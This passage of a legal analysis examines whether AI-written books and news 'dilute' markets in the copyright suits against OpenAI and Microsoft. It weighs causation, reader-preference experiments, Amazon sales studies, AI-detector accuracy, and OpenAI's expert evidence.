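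The same footnote says Judge Stein owes the Office no deference. It cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reading of unclear language. That ruling applies to the Justice Department's reading as well.

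## Can the harm be traced to the copying of particular works?

If Judge Stein rejects the Justice Department's argument and holds that dilution can count under factor four, the authors would still have to connect their lost sales to the alleged copying. This is hard because the loss comes from AI-written books as a whole. People write those books with models from many companies, each trained on billions of documents, and a romance novelist who sues may hold the copyright to a dozen of those documents. If OpenAI had left her books out of its training data, GPT-4 would almost certainly write romances just as well, and she would lose just as many readers to them.

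Courts usually test for cause by asking what would have happened without the wrongful act. For dilution, the answer depends on whether one imagines removing only one novelist's books from the training data, removing everyone's books from it, or removing the AI-written novels from the market.

### A world with the copying and a world without it

Judge Chhabria recognized this problem in *Kadrey* and asked how the threat to the authors' sales if developers can copy their books compares with the threat if they can't. On this approach, only the difference is an effect of the copying. It isn't enough for an author to show that she is losing readers to AI, because a model trained only on Jane Austen, licensed books and public-domain documents could write romances too, and she would have no copyright complaint about that model.

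The comparison requires estimating how much worse the model would write without the books and how many readers would notice or care. Even if the prose were clumsier, someone who reads five romances a week on a cheap subscription may put up with it, and leaving out the books would then save human authors very few sales.

The direct way to make the first estimate is to train the same model twice, with and without the books. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of GPT-4. A pair of smaller models could stand in, though books might matter more or less to them than to a large model. Because OpenAI has the training data and the authors don't, the authors could argue that OpenAI should bear the risk of any uncertainty. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in an antitrust case, *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), where it let a cinema owner recover damages based on a reasonable estimate because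 the film distributors' conspiracy had made exact proof impossible. But the jury in *Bigelow* had already found a wrong and needed only to put a figure on the loss, whereas a court considering fair use is still deciding whether there was a wrong.

Chhabria's question also doesn't make entirely clear which books to take away. Read literally, it removes only the plaintiffs' own. In a passage that Legal Newsline quotes, he similarly wrote that their potentially winning argument was that Meta "copied their works to create a product that will likely flood the market". But thirteen authors' books can't have determined whether the model would flood the market. His prediction makes sense only if the relevant copying is of protected books in general, which is how he describes it elsewhere in the opinion.

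### An example with invented numbers

Suppose readers spend a fixed amount on romances each year, and one novelist would earn $100,000 if there were no AI-written books. AI-written romances take 10 per cent of the genre's sales, and the loss falls evenly on human authors, so she earns $90,000. If the models had been trained without any unlicensed books, their romances would have taken 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows how her income would change if developers left various books out of training.

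| Books left out of training | AI share of sales | Her income | Loss due to copying those books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $90,000 | – |
| Only hers | 10% | $90,000 | nothing measurable |
| All 212 in the lawsuit | 9.99% | $90,010 | $10 |
| All unlicensed books | 8% | $92,000 | $2,000 |

The novelist has lost $10,000 to AI. She would still have lost $8,000 if developers had copied nothing without permission, so even a court that accepts dilution should disregard that part. The other $2,000 comes from unlicensed copying. It is 2 per cent of what she would have earned without AI, which a court might or might not call substantial. Almost all of it results from the copying of other people's books rather than her own.

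The result depends heavily on the 8 per cent figure. If models trained without unlicensed books wrote such poor fiction that they took only 1 per cent of sales, unlicensed copying would account for $9,000 of her loss instead of $2,000. If they took 9.9 per cent, it would account for $100. This is why it matters whether books made OpenAI's models better at fiction. Nelson's evidence in the *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* that OpenAI valued books for their prose supports a figure well below 10 per cent, but it isn't enough for a court to determine the exact figure.

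A developer who can't copy a book for free can pay to license it. If most publishers would have agreed to license their books, the lawful model would have trained on much the same library and also taken close to 10 per cent of sales. The authors' two market arguments are therefore in tension. They cite more than 120 licensing agreements as evidence that a market for training data works, but the better that market works, the less of the dilution they can blame on the lack of a licence. They could answer that most novelists would have refused, or would have demanded a royalty on each new book, which would have reduced the number produced.

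### One novel, 212 books or every book

The first argument for asking only about the novelist's own books comes from the statute. Under section 107, courts consider "the use made of a work", and under section 501, only the owner of a right can sue for its infringement. She can't sue over the copying of someone else's romance, so it seems odd for her to rely on the harm that copying does her.

If courts took this approach, though, no dilution claim could succeed. A developer could copy every romance ever published, and each author's claim would fail because her own books had made no difference. Courts have faced a similar problem in tort law. When several factories pollute a river and no one factory's waste would have done any damage alone, courts have sometimes held all of them responsible. This comparison gives the authors only limited help, because every factory wrongs the same farmer downstream,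 whereas a developer who copies another author's novel without permission wrongs that author rather than the plaintiff.

A court could instead consider all the works in the lawsuit together. Those are the works before it, but the answer would then depend on who happened to sue. In the example, the 212 books account for $10 of the novelist's loss. If Judge Stein certified a class with many thousands more books, that figure would rise even though nothing had changed for her. Class actions aren't supposed to have this effect, because the Rules Enabling Act forbids procedural rules from enlarging substantive rights, a limit the Supreme Court applied to class actions in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). Chhabria didn't need to address this because, as Midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025) notes, his ruling concerned only the thirteen plaintiffs' individual claims.

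Although *Campbell*'s question about widespread conduct seems to favour the broadest comparison, with all unlicensed books left out, courts have used it to consider more people copying the same work, not more works being copied. In *Texaco*, the worry was that many companies would photocopy articles from the same journals. The Internet Archive lent out many books, but a publisher lost sales of a particular book because people could borrow that book. If a judge asks only what would happen if every developer trained on one particular novel, there would still be no measurable effect, because none of the models would be noticeably better for having trained on it.

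Asking what would happen if the conduct became widespread helps the authors only if the conduct is training on books in bulk without permission. That is a fair description of what they accuse OpenAI of doing. No developer decides to copy one romance, so treating the case as if it were about a single book would be artificial. The defendants also rely on the whole collection when they say the copying served to produce a model that helps people with countless tasks, since no single novel was necessary for that. If one book contributes too little to cause any harm, it also contributes too little to produce the benefits.

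The defendants can reply that factor one is about the purpose of a use, not how much each work contributes. A researcher who analyses a million articles has a research purpose in copying every one of them. This is a good answer about purpose, but it doesn't explain why a court should count the public benefits of the whole model under factor four, as the Justice Department wants, while measuring harm one book at a time.

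The authors' best reading is probably that a judge should ask how all unlicensed training on books affects sales of the particular novel at issue. This fits the singular "work" in factor four and still lets the court consider copying on the scale at which it happens. In the example, the loss under this reading is $2,000. Each author would also need evidence about books like hers, since a famous thriller writer might lose nothing while a new romance novelist loses far more than 2 per cent.

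### An experiment with one author's books at a time

The connection between an author's books and a model's output is much easier to see with fine-tuning than with pretraining. Pretraining uses billions of documents, so one author's books have very little influence. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a small collection, which can be a single novelist's complete works.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how fine-tuning a model on an author's works affects its imitations of that author. They recruited writers with master's degrees in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz, a plaintiff in *Kadrey*. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task, with instructions and a few examples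 in the prompts. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written passage and the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 experts, drawn from the same trained writers, and 516 college-educated members of the public. None of the experts judged their own work. Together the two groups made 10,920 judgements. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The percentages for fine-tuned models are the paper's own, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

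| Readers | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 74% | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 80% | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers clearly preferred the human passages before fine-tuning, but afterwards they clearly preferred the AI passages on style and modestly preferred them on quality. The paper also gives the 74 per cent as an odds ratio of 8.16, which sounds more dramatic because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. General readers slightly preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, although they agreed very little about which passages were good.

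Fine-tuning a model on an author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3 per cent of what the trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. That figure excludes the work of turning raw passages into a novel, which Chakrabarty and colleagues say the models couldn't yet do by themselves. A leading AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. If people sold books made with fine-tuned models, it would therefore be hard to tell that a model had written them, let alone which one.

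The experiment comes closer to Chhabria's comparison than any evidence of causation the authors offered in *Kadrey*, because it compares models with and without further training on a particular author's books. GPT-4o is also one of the seven models in the New York book cases. But the researchers did the copying that made the difference when they fine-tuned the model, whereas the New York authors are suing over how OpenAI built it. GPT-4o had presumably trained on many books before the experiment, so even the prompted results can't show how well it would have written without them.

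It's also not clear that the improvement in quality came from the particular author's books. The amount an author had written made almost no difference to how well her fine-tuned model did. The researchers found that fine-tuning removed habits that trained readers dislike in AI writing, especially clichés. Perhaps training on any good novelist would have done much of that, even one whose books are out of copyright. Neither of the paper's two AI conditions tests this. The gain in style more plausibly came from the author's own books, but copyright doesn't protect style as such. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which reports a similar reversal among expert readers, calls the result "style extraction" and accepts this legal limit.

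The experiment also didn't measure any author's sales. Readers chose between two imitations of Han Kang, one by a person and one by a machine, so the results don't show that anyone would choose the machine's version over a novel by Han Kang. They are better evidence about the prospects of the people who wrote the human passages, whose own fiction may one day have to compete with cheap AI writing that readers prefer. Those writers would have a dilution complaint even though nobody had fine-tuned a model on their work.

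Tuhin Chakrabarty, the computer scientist who led the experiment, is an expert witness for the book plaintiffs. In October, Judge Stein barred the plaintiffs from using a separate study he wrote of the book market, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The order didn't rule on any other evidence of market harm. Chakrabarty's role is a reason to examine the experiment's design carefully, but the researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

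### Sag's test for a particular source

Matthew Sag doubts that better evidence could fix the dilution theory. He calls it "speculation about collective harms" and thinks it fits badly into a system built on individual rights. An author owns rights in particular books, but her complaint is about the combined effect of everyone's books on a model and of that model's output on everyone. In the invented example, the novelist's $2,000 loss comes from the copying of books she doesn't own. Sag thinks dilution is wrong in theory and expects it to be "impossible to prove in practice".

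Sag makes a related point about licensing. He argues that training data is enormously valuable taken together, but any one work contributes a negligible amount, so finding and paying every owner would cost more than most of the permissions are worth. The same mismatch makes dilution hard to trace to particular works. But his argument concerns how to divide the value, and it doesn't show that the combined harm is small.

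Sag does allow for a narrower harm, which he calls "indirect expressive substitution". It can arise when a developer uses information extracted from a particular source to create a direct substitute for that source, and this weakens the financial incentive to produce the source's original content. The output doesn't need to repeat the source's wording. He thinks a court could weigh this harm under factor four, and that the evidence might go against OpenAI and Microsoft.

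Suppose CNET, which belongs to Ziff Davis, buys twenty laptops and spends a month testing their batteries. Someone asks a chatbot which laptop lasts longest, and it gives CNET's results in its own words. That person now has no reason to visit CNET, and if enough people get their answers this way, CNET may stop testing laptops. Nobody else ran these tests, so the chatbot couldn't have answered without CNET's article. One can therefore trace CNET's loss to the use of that article without knowing anything about the rest of the training data.

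Dilution involves no such connection. A new romance competes with a novelist's books whether or not the model trained on them, and removing them from the training data wouldn't bring her readers back. Sag's category could apply to original reporting, product tests and perhaps a gardening guide based on the author's own trials. It seems to help most novelists very little, because people rarely read a novel for information they could get from a summary.

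The test becomes harder to apply when many sources contain the same information. If twenty newspapers report an election result, a chatbot could still report it if any one of them were missing, so none can easily say that the answer came from its work. The source is easiest to trace when a chatbot fetches an identifiable article to answer a question. When the information comes from training alone, even the developer may not know which document supplied it.

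The Roosevelt example in *Google Books* is also a problem for Sag's exception. There, a biographer's lost sale generally didn't count because the reader wanted only a fact, and CNET's battery times are facts too. One possible distinction is that a service that routinely replaces a source may put it out of business, whereas a single lost sale doesn't stop anyone from writing biographies. Sag (2024) seems to have had something like this in mind when he titled his *Fordham Law Review* section on the subject "Pervasive or Systematic Indirect Expressive Substitution". But then whether a loss counts depends partly on scale, which opponents of dilution reject. Sag can fairly say that his version is limited to identifiable sources, but he still needs to explain why losing readers to a service that repeats one's facts is a copyright harm when losing them to new novels is not.

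He also accepts that downloading books from pirate libraries could count under factor four if the developer bypassed a real market for lawful copies. He notes that publishers generally weren't selling digital collections for training, so he thinks the court has to decide whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was a reasonable alternative. Causation is simple here because each pirated copy is one that the developer didn't buy. But the sums are small for any one author. At an assumed $15 each, one copy of every book in the lawsuit would cost $3,180.

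Two other law professors, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman, also filed in support of neither party, according to Hendrix.

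## Have AI-written books reduced the sales of human-written ones?

Readers are buying AI-written books in large numbers, at least in self-published fiction. It's harder to tell whether human authors have lost sales as a result, because some readers may be buying more books than before, and some human-written books would have sold fewer copies anyway. Two research teams have studied the question using Amazon data, and OpenAI's economic expert has studied the plaintiffs' own books. None has shown how many sales, if any, human authors lost to AI.

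### How many AI-written books there are

The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to about 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

AI seems to account for most of the increase. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Reimers and Waldfogel ran an AI detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 e-books. It flagged almost none of those from before 2023, but 30 per cent of new releases during 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and over 60 per cent at times in 2025. These shares are close to what they would be if AI had produced every release above the 2022 level. The growth is fastest in non-fiction, whereas most of the 212 books in the lawsuit are fiction. Monthly releases of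 travel books peaked about nine times higher in 2025 than in 2022, and self-help books about five times higher.

Outside Amazon the evidence is patchier. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the number of new titles with an ISBN, the standard identifier for published books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later count of 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025, up 38.7 per cent in a year. That implies about 2.5 million self-published titles in 2024, more than the 2.37 million counted for all titles that year, so the two counts can't be on the same basis.

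Many of the new books hardly sell. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books in the same category that came out in the same month, and estimated that those with detected AI text receive 61 per cent fewer customer ratings than the others. The number of new titles is therefore a poor guide to how many readers AI-written books have.

### Sales of 14,419 self-published books

Chakrabarty and colleagues had better data on sales. One of the five largest American trade publishers gave them its daily records of Amazon e-book sales, which cover about 95 per cent of copies sold. They took a random sample of 14,419 romances, thrillers, fantasy novels and other genre books released between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all of them self-published. They left out books with practically no sales, followed the rest until the end of June 2026, and ran an AI detector called Pangram on each book's full text.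 None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI-written text.

The table shows how the books divided up over their launch period, which runs from any pre-orders to 90 days after release.

| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
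| Over 50% (also counted in the row above) | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues classify books above the 25 per cent threshold as having "substantial AI text". On average, these books earned about half as much as books with no detected AI text. They were also less common among the biggest sellers, making up 10 per cent of books in the top 5 per cent. But these figures are averages over more than three years, during which the share of the sample's sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

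A few books with substantial AI text sold extremely well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year for $643,000, and eight books under one author's name brought in $1.7 million, both before Amazon's cut. But of the 824 authors the researchers tracked, only 311 published more books per month after their first book with substantial AI text.

People do buy some of these books, so it's wrong to dismiss them all as slop. But "AI-written" describes many of them only loosely. A novelist who wrote 70 per cent of a book and had a model draft the rest would exceed the 25 per cent threshold for AI text. Books that were mostly AI text earned 7.1 per cent of the revenue.

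The study also doesn't identify which company's model wrote which books, a gap that troubled Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey*. Reimers and Waldfogel partly fill it by citing an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them exclusively self-published. In that survey, 45 per cent said they used AI to assist with their work, and 85 per cent of those users used ChatGPT.

### What the detector might get wrong

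Pangram, an AI-text detector, wrongly flags 0.04 per cent of human texts as AI-written, according to its maker. But a single flagged passage is enough to remove a book from the "no AI text" group. If Pangram checked 200 passages in each novel and made independent errors at that rate, about 8 per cent of purely human novels would have at least one false flag. Nearly all of these would be placed in the group with up to 25 per cent AI text.

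Mistaking AI-written text for human writing is the more worrying error. Pangram's maker reports that the detector misses only 0.14 per cent of AI texts, but people who sell AI-written books have a reason to disguise them. In Chakrabarty's earlier fine-tuning experiment, a leading detector missed nearly all the passages from fine-tuned models. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, also cautions that detectors' accuracy "varies sharply with how the text was produced".

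AI text that Pangram missed could affect the study's main conclusion. Revenue has fallen even among books with no detected AI text, so Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that human authors must be earning less. But if a growing number of those books are really AI-written and sell poorly, they would lower the group's average revenue even if no human author lost a sale. Reimers and Waldfogel also used Pangram, so their results don't provide an independent check on its accuracy.

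### Where the 54 per cent fall comes from

The most striking figures in the study compare the first quarter of 2023 with the first quarter of 2026. The number of books that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Dividing one by the other gives the change in revenue per selling book:

8.9 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 0.46

The average selling book earned about 54 per cent less in 2026 than in 2023. Total copies sold grew 7.3-fold, but the number of selling books grew faster, so copies sold per book fell by about 62 per cent.

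Much of the fall could come from the makeup of the sample, so it is weaker evidence of dilution than it looks. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so every book in it was new in the first quarter of that year. By the first quarter of 2026, it held thirteen quarters' worth of books, most of them months or years old. Older books usually sell fewer copies, but any that sells even one still counts as a selling book.

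Suppose, with invented numbers, that people publish 100 novels every quarter and nobody uses AI. Each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $400 in every quarter after that. In the thirteenth quarter, the 100 new novels earn $100,000 in total and the 1,200 older ones earn $480,000. Average earnings per novel have fallen 55 per cent since the first quarter, from $1,000 to $446, although no author is worse off than an author at the same stage three years earlier.

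The example shows that a fall of this size can occur without any dilution, so the 54 per cent figure can't establish that dilution happened. Real books don't follow such a regular schedule, and a novel that comes out in late March has only a few days of sales in its first quarter, which has the opposite effect.

The sample also started small. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that it grew 38.3-fold over the period. If it ended at 14,419 books, it began with fewer than 400, and a few bestsellers among those could change every later comparison.

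The 8.9-fold growth in revenue also doesn't describe the e-book market as a whole, because the sample leaves out books published before 2023. If a reader buys a new AI-written thriller instead of one from 2015, the purchase adds to the sample's revenue, but the older book's lost sale doesn't appear in it. This omission matters because the lawsuit is over books that are mostly years old.

### Comparing books over their first 90 days

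Chakrabarty and colleagues make a better comparison by measuring every book over its launch period. A novel from 2025 then has as long to sell as one from 2023, so it doesn't matter that the sample fills up with older books.

Launch revenue per selling book rose in 2024, including for books with no AI text, but by 2025 it was lower than in 2023. Over those two years it fell in six of the eight genres, and in seven of the eight among books with no AI text. The fall among books with no AI text addresses the simplest objection, that poorly selling AI books lower the average while human authors earn as much as ever.

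Dilution doesn't easily explain the rise in 2024, when AI-written books were already spreading quickly. The effect could build up as these books accumulate, but three years of releases aren't enough to tell a delayed effect from an ordinary bad year.

The 2025 books with no AI text also aren't by the same people as the 2023 ones, and newcomers might be less popular. Some successful authors may have started using AI, which would take their sales out of the "no AI text" group. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors were more likely to adopt AI, which would have the opposite effect, but that better authors had also begun to use it by 2025. Following the same authors over time would help to distinguish these changes in the group from sales lost to AI-written books.

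The larger difficulty is that there is no comparable set of books unaffected by AI to serve as a control, so it's hard to know what human authors would have earned otherwise. Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest to a control by comparing genres. AI text appeared last, and was least common, in the fantasy, supernatural and horror group, where launch revenue for books with no AI text rose by 35 per cent. They think a general downturn is therefore unlikely to explain the falls in other genres.

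The contrast is consistent with dilution and is the best evidence in the paper, but it depends heavily on one genre, fantasy. A fashion for fantasy would have raised that genre's revenue regardless of AI's effect on romance. That fashion might even explain why AI-written books came late to fantasy, if fantasy readers are choosier or the books are harder to generate.

The study also examines whether books with no AI text hold fewer of a genre's top 25 places when AI accounts for more of its new books. They held about 88 per cent of the places where AI was rarest and 63 per cent where it was most common. Some of that difference would appear even if readers chose at random, because more of the books available to them would be AI-written. The researchers also ranked only the books in their sample, not Amazon's full list. Science fiction makes up only 3.1 per cent of the sample, or about eleven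 new books a month, so early on its "top 25" could include nearly every science fiction book they had.

Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more books were available on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can try an unknown author at no extra cost, which may help AI-written books. Human authors could also lose income on the service without losing readers, because Amazon pays authors from a monthly fund according to how many pages people read. Extra reading of AI-written books lowers the rate per page unless Amazon enlarges the fund. The sales data don't separate subscription reading from purchases, so the study can't measure this.

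Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are "associational" and that the size of the effect is specific to Amazon. They also say the overall effect on welfare is unclear, because readers may gain from more variety and lower prices. Elsewhere they write that the study documents the "depressive effect" of AI-written books on sales of human-written ones, but the more cautious description fits their evidence better.

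Even if AI caused the whole decline, the evidence would fit the New York case poorly. The newest of the seven models in the book suits came out in 2024, so OpenAI almost certainly didn't train any of them on novels from 2025. An author whose 2025 novel sold poorly would be losing sales of a book that wasn't in the training data. She could cite the decline as a sign that her older books are losing sales too, but the study didn't examine books from before 2023.

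### Familiar phrases and missing labels

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether successful AI-written books borrow from existing ones. They looked for runs of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example from the AI-written books is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases covered 45.0 per cent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7 per cent in the 50 top-earning books with none and 19.1 per cent in 200 books that won or were nominated for literary prizes.

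The researchers say their measure can't show that a model copied any specific book. Human genre writers also scored nearly twice as high as the literary authors, so most of the overlap probably comes from the kind of fiction being written. Copyright wouldn't normally protect the short phrases that overlap. If the AI-written books did sell well because they copied particular novels, the novelists would have a conventional copying claim and wouldn't need the dilution theory.

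AI-written books may also sell because buyers don't know that AI wrote them. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this lack of disclosure may give AI-written books an advantage, though they have no data to test it. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that the reviewer suspected AI authorship in 4.4 per cent of them. The rate was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI, but that was only 13 of 37 reviews. All the books were non-fiction, so the results are a limited guide to what novel readers notice.

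The missing labels complicate the legal argument. If many readers would reject a romance once they knew a model had written it, human authors would regain some sales if Amazon labeled such books, without any change in how OpenAI trained its models. Part of the loss would then come from concealment, for which Amazon and the sellers would be responsible.

### The order barring the study

In October, Judge Stein barred the book plaintiffs from using Chakrabarty and colleagues' paper. The plaintiffs had originally relied on the paper, which addressed one of the gaps that defeated the authors' case in *Kadrey*. The defendants contended that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it. The plaintiffs and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations, but on 2 October 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that they would no longer rely on the paper.

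Four days later, PayAuthors reports, Judge Stein granted the defendants' motion "without opposition" in a single paragraph that also struck a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, another of the plaintiffs' experts. The judge didn't decide who had paid for the research or whether its findings were sound.

The order therefore gives no reason to think the study is wrong. The study's weaknesses are in its sample and comparisons, and don't depend on who funded it. The source of the sales data also deserves some attention, because the data came from a major publisher and the publishers' main trade association supports the plaintiffs. The researchers have released their code, but their agreement with the publisher forbids releasing the sales records, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

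The order applies only to the class plaintiffs, so an amicus could still have cited the paper. It's unclear whether any did. Sag, who filed his brief on 29 October, describes the plaintiffs' alleged harms as "largely unsupported".

### Whether human authors are writing less

Reimers and Waldfogel, however, found that the number of human-written books and their popularity had both stayed stable. They studied a sample of about 331,000 of the ten million e-books released between 2020 and 2025, covering all 30 of Amazon's book categories.

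The researchers also collected every book from 2008 to 2025 in eight narrower categories, including fantasy, romantasy (romantic fantasy) and mysteries with women detectives. Authors active before language models arrived released more books after 2023. Some of that increase came from their own use of AI. The latest version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that their output of books written without AI held steady.

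The plaintiffs' main argument for counting dilution is that it discourages people from writing, and so far there is little sign of that. But it's early, and output can hold steady while pay falls. A novelist whose income drops may finish the series she has started before she gives up, and someone with another job may keep writing for very little money.

Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that human-written books are as popular as before is harder to reconcile with Chakrabarty and colleagues' results, but the two teams measured different things. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most books, so they mainly counted each book's customer ratings, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Ratings track sales closely, but they don't show what readers paid. The sample also includes cookbooks, textbooks and books from traditional publishers, so the average could hide a loss among self-published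 romance writers.

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much AI-written books add to consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond the price they pay. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, they thought language models could eventually raise that surplus by a quarter to a half. By May, after using AI detection to separate AI-written books from human-written ones, they put the gain at about 7 per cent for 2025. The first figure was a long-run projection, so the two aren't quite comparable, but the change suggests that most of the extra books matter little to readers.

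Neither team can say how many buyers of an AI-written book would otherwise have bought a human-written one. Reimers and Waldfogel cite research with stronger evidence of displacement on a large stock-image site, where AI tools sharply reduced the output of images made without AI. That result may not apply to books, because people who need a stock image probably care less about who made it than novel readers care about the author.

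### OpenAI's study of the plaintiffs' books

Gregory Leonard, OpenAI's economic expert, is the only one of these researchers who looked at the books in the lawsuit. He found no systematic decline in their sales trend after OpenAI launched its products. He also analysed prices for some of the books and found no statistically significant effect. Finally, he compared sales trends for over 100 of the books in the lawsuit with those of a control group of books that OpenAI hadn't used for training, and found no significant difference.

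The third comparison is badly suited to finding dilution. If AI-written thrillers take readers from human thriller writers, they do so whether or not a model trained on a particular writer's books. Sales in both of Leonard's groups would fall together, and the difference between them would stay near zero even if the losses were huge. His method would work much better for detecting direct substitution, which would reduce sales of only the copied books.

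If copied and uncopied books lost equal sales, OpenAI could argue that copying a particular book makes no difference to its sales. That would help OpenAI on causation, but it wouldn't show that the authors lost nothing.

Leonard's first comparison is more relevant, because it could show a general fall in human authors' sales. But books with substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023, so figures that stopped a year or two after ChatGPT's launch would miss most of their growth. Sales of older novels also fluctuate for unrelated reasons, such as a television adaptation or a new book in the same series.

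This unpredictability also limits the control-group comparison, because a real loss may not be statistically significant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical book's yearly sales rise or fall unpredictably by about 40 per cent. With 100 books in each group, the groups would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant on a standard test, so a loss of 5 per cent would usually be missed. OpenAI's brief doesn't give a margin of error for Leonard's result.

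The lawsuit covers 212 books, so "over 100" could mean that he excluded nearly half from the control-group comparison. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the rest didn't meet his criteria, partly because some had net sales that were too low. Excluding low sellers is sensible, since a drop from 30 copies one year to 18 the next reveals very little. But it concentrates the comparison on the stronger sellers of already famous authors, the group Chhabria thought AI was least likely to hurt.

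OpenAI also relies on testimony from the plaintiffs, who said they didn't know of any particular sales they had lost. This is weak evidence either way, because an author would be unlikely to know that a reader had chosen another book instead, even if this happened often.

OpenAI has a better point when it says the authors criticize Leonard's work but offer no empirical analysis of their own. The most useful test would probably track sales of older books by traditionally published novelists with modest sales, and compare genres with many AI-written titles to genres with few. Leonard's control-group comparison left out low sellers, and Chakrabarty and colleagues included hardly any traditionally published books. The authors and their publishers have the royalty records for such a study.

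## Has AI-written text diluted the market for news?

The news plaintiffs say AI takes readers from them in two ways. Chatbots answer questions that people used to bring to news sites, and other companies use language models to fill websites with machine-written news. Only the second is plainly market dilution, since it adds a large supply of new articles that compete for the same readers, but there is less evidence for it. Researchers have counted machine-written news sites but know very little about who reads them. Nearly all the studies of lost traffic are about AI answers, and the best one is about Google, which isn't a defendant.

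### Where a chatbot's answer falls

A chatbot's answer that repeats a reporter's sentences is direct substitution. The parties disagree about answers that give only the facts, such as when a hurricane will make landfall. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says the publishers' experts argue that ChatGPT replaces news because it satisfies "user demand for information". It replies that the court in *Google Books* already rejected this argument.

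The dispute is mainly about ChatGPT answers that restate facts in new words, which Sag would treat as a separate category from both copying and dilution. Most answers seem to be of this kind. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. These counts don't cover close paraphrase, which the publishers also complain about.

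The parties also disagree about which copying causes the loss. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI says the publishers confuse training with web browsing, which lets ChatGPT discuss current news. OpenAI is right that the two need to be separated. A model that finished training in the spring contains no information about this morning's Senate vote, so if its answer about the vote keeps a reader from visiting the *Chicago Tribune*'s site, the cause is the article it fetched today. Strong evidence that chatbots divert readers might therefore have little bearing on whether training was fair. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) reports that the publishers are pressing their claims about fetching and output only against Microsoft for now, because a sanctions motion against OpenAI is pending. OpenAI has nevertheless asked Judge Stein to rule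 that its browsing is fair use.

### What a million articles would cost

According to PPC Land, the publishers' evidence on machine-written news includes a calculation that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices.

The sum is easy to reconstruct. A million such articles contain 500 million words. OpenAI charges by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and English text averages about four tokens for every three words:

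500 million × 4/3 ≈ 667 million tokens

OpenAI has charged $10 per million tokens for text that GPT-4o writes, so the text of a million articles would cost $6,670. A short instruction for each article would add about $130 in total, bringing the cost to about two-thirds of a cent per article. With GPT-4o mini, at $0.60 per million tokens, the million articles would cost about $400.

The calculation is sound, but the $6,800 covers only the writing, and someone still has to do the reporting. A site that rewrites other outlets' stories has to feed them into the model, which would add roughly $1,700 per million articles at GPT-4o's prices. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or about $4,000 each, and much of that pays for reporting.

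The low cost of producing these articles is also a reason not to infer lost readers from the number published. Suppose advertisers pay a site $5 per thousand page views. An article that cost two-thirds of a cent to write would earn that back on its second view. An operator could therefore make money from a million articles that almost nobody reads, and those articles might take hardly any readers from the Times.

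### Prism News

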